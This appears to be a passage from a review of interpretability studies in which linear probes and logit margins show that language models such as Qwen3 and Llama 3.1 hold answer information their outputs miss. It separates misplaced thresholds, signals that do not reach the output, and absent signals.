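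h′ = h + ((k − p) / ‖w‖²) w

The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B when the researchers made this change at six layers. BBQ is a test of social bias, and the GSM8K problems here are multiple-choice.

| Dataset | Model | Knowledge probe | Model after the change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 76.3 | 73.5 |
| BBQ, age | 59.9 | 89.1 | 76.8 |
| BBQ, religion | 67.6 | 78.1 | 68.8 |
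| GSM8K | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

On several tests of general knowledge, by contrast, the knowledge probe scored within a point of the model, so the hidden states revealed almost nothing about the right option beyond what the model's choice already reflected.

Park and colleagues found that the angle between the two probes' weights grew in later layers, to almost 90 degrees. In Llama, datasets with larger angles had larger gaps between the knowledge probe and the model's choices (rank correlation 0.98 over eight datasets). The trend in Qwen2.5 7B was weaker (0.62) and could be due to chance.

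Some of this pattern probably follows from the labels. When a model is right 90% of the time, the correct option and the chosen option match on 90% of the questions, so the two probes will have similar weights. When it is right only half the time, the probes learn from labels that differ on half the questions.

The intervention shows that changing the hidden state along the prediction probe's directions changes the model's choice. It is weaker evidence that the model had the right answer and failed to use it, because the knowledge probe was trained on labelled examples from the same test. For example, "undetermined" is the correct option for about half of the BBQ questions. Llama chose it 13% to 27% of the time, while the knowledge probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time. A probe could do better than the model partly by learning how often "undetermined" is right.

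Consistent with this concern, probes trained on one dataset were often of little use on another, although transfer between datasets that need similar skills sometimes worked. On the other hand, changing a single layer raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2% when it answered TruthfulQA questions in its own words, a slightly larger gain than on the multiple-choice version (58.8% to 60.6%).

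### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues built a task that shows more precisely where information is lost. They gave models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked them to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had a single change that made them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of them, so it was right 50% of the time.

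A linear probe on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The researchers filled in each of 30 logical structures with 20 topics and always tested the probe on a structure it had not seen in training.

They then looked at the logit margin between YES and NO. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. The margin was always positive, so the model always answered YES, but it tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. Most of the probe's signal had therefore reached the output, even though it did not change the model's answers.

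Villuri and colleagues therefore fitted a new cut-off of about 2.93. They chose it on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions were valid.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The margin's AUROC hardly changed (0.880 before and 0.893 after, on slightly fewer questions). The examples seem mainly to have lowered the margins until zero was a sensible cut-off.

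The table compares three sizes of Qwen3. "Own answers" are free-form replies, and the last row applies a fitted cut-off to the margin.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy of own answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one because it wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies. Reading the margin avoids this problem.

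The cut-off also explains much of the effect of changing the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). The margin's AUROC varied much less than accuracy did.

The probe's score of 0.964 reflects more than logical reasoning. A probe still reached 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises, so some invalid conclusions must have been implausible on their own. The premises mattered more when an invalid conclusion used the same words with their roles swapped. In those cases, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

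### A misplaced threshold, a missed output or no signal

When a model's answers are no better than guessing, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible causes by comparing the probe with the margin.

| Cause | Probe's AUROC | Margin's AUROC | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | A new cut-off on the output scores |
| Signal misses the output | High | Near 0.5 | Reading or changing the hidden states |
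| No signal found | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither of these |

Qwen3-0.6B's failure on the logic task came mostly from a misplaced threshold. The probe still outperformed the margin by 0.076 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.096), which suggests that a small part of the signal also did not reach the output. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's lead was only 0.008.

In a second task, the models had to follow an ant's moves on a grid and check a statement of where it ended up. Invalid statements used the final positions of other ants, so the statement alone did not show whether it was valid. Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was almost no linear signal for the probe to find.

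With two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This is closer to the case where a signal does not reach the output, although the margin was somewhat informative and the probe was far from perfect. Real cases can easily be mixtures.

Some failures fit none of the three causes. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the margin's AUROC in the 4-billion-parameter model fell to 0.03 for one order of the options. The information had reached the output almost intact, but with the letters swapped. Reversing the answers would fix this, but moving the cut-off would not.

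The comparison doesn't test whether the model uses every kind of signal. When a model has to choose between YES and NO, the margin determines its answer, so anything that moves the margin across the cut-off changes the output. The extra information the probe finds may not affect the answer, and Villuri and colleagues did not change the hidden states to check whether it does.

Their diagnosis may also explain why the hint Slobodkin and colleagues added to the prompt made Flan-UL2 abstain much more often but hardly affected the probe. We would expect this if the hint mainly corrected a misplaced threshold.

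The SelfAware experiment can't distinguish these causes because it didn't measure how likely the model was to decline each question. One could record the probability that each reply will open with a refusal, before the model generates it, and calculate the AUROC of that probability. A high value would suggest that the threshold is the cause, and a value near 0.5 would suggest that the signal doesn't reach the output. In ConfabQA, Qwen3-1.7B often started a refusal and then answered anyway, so the test should also score the finished replies.
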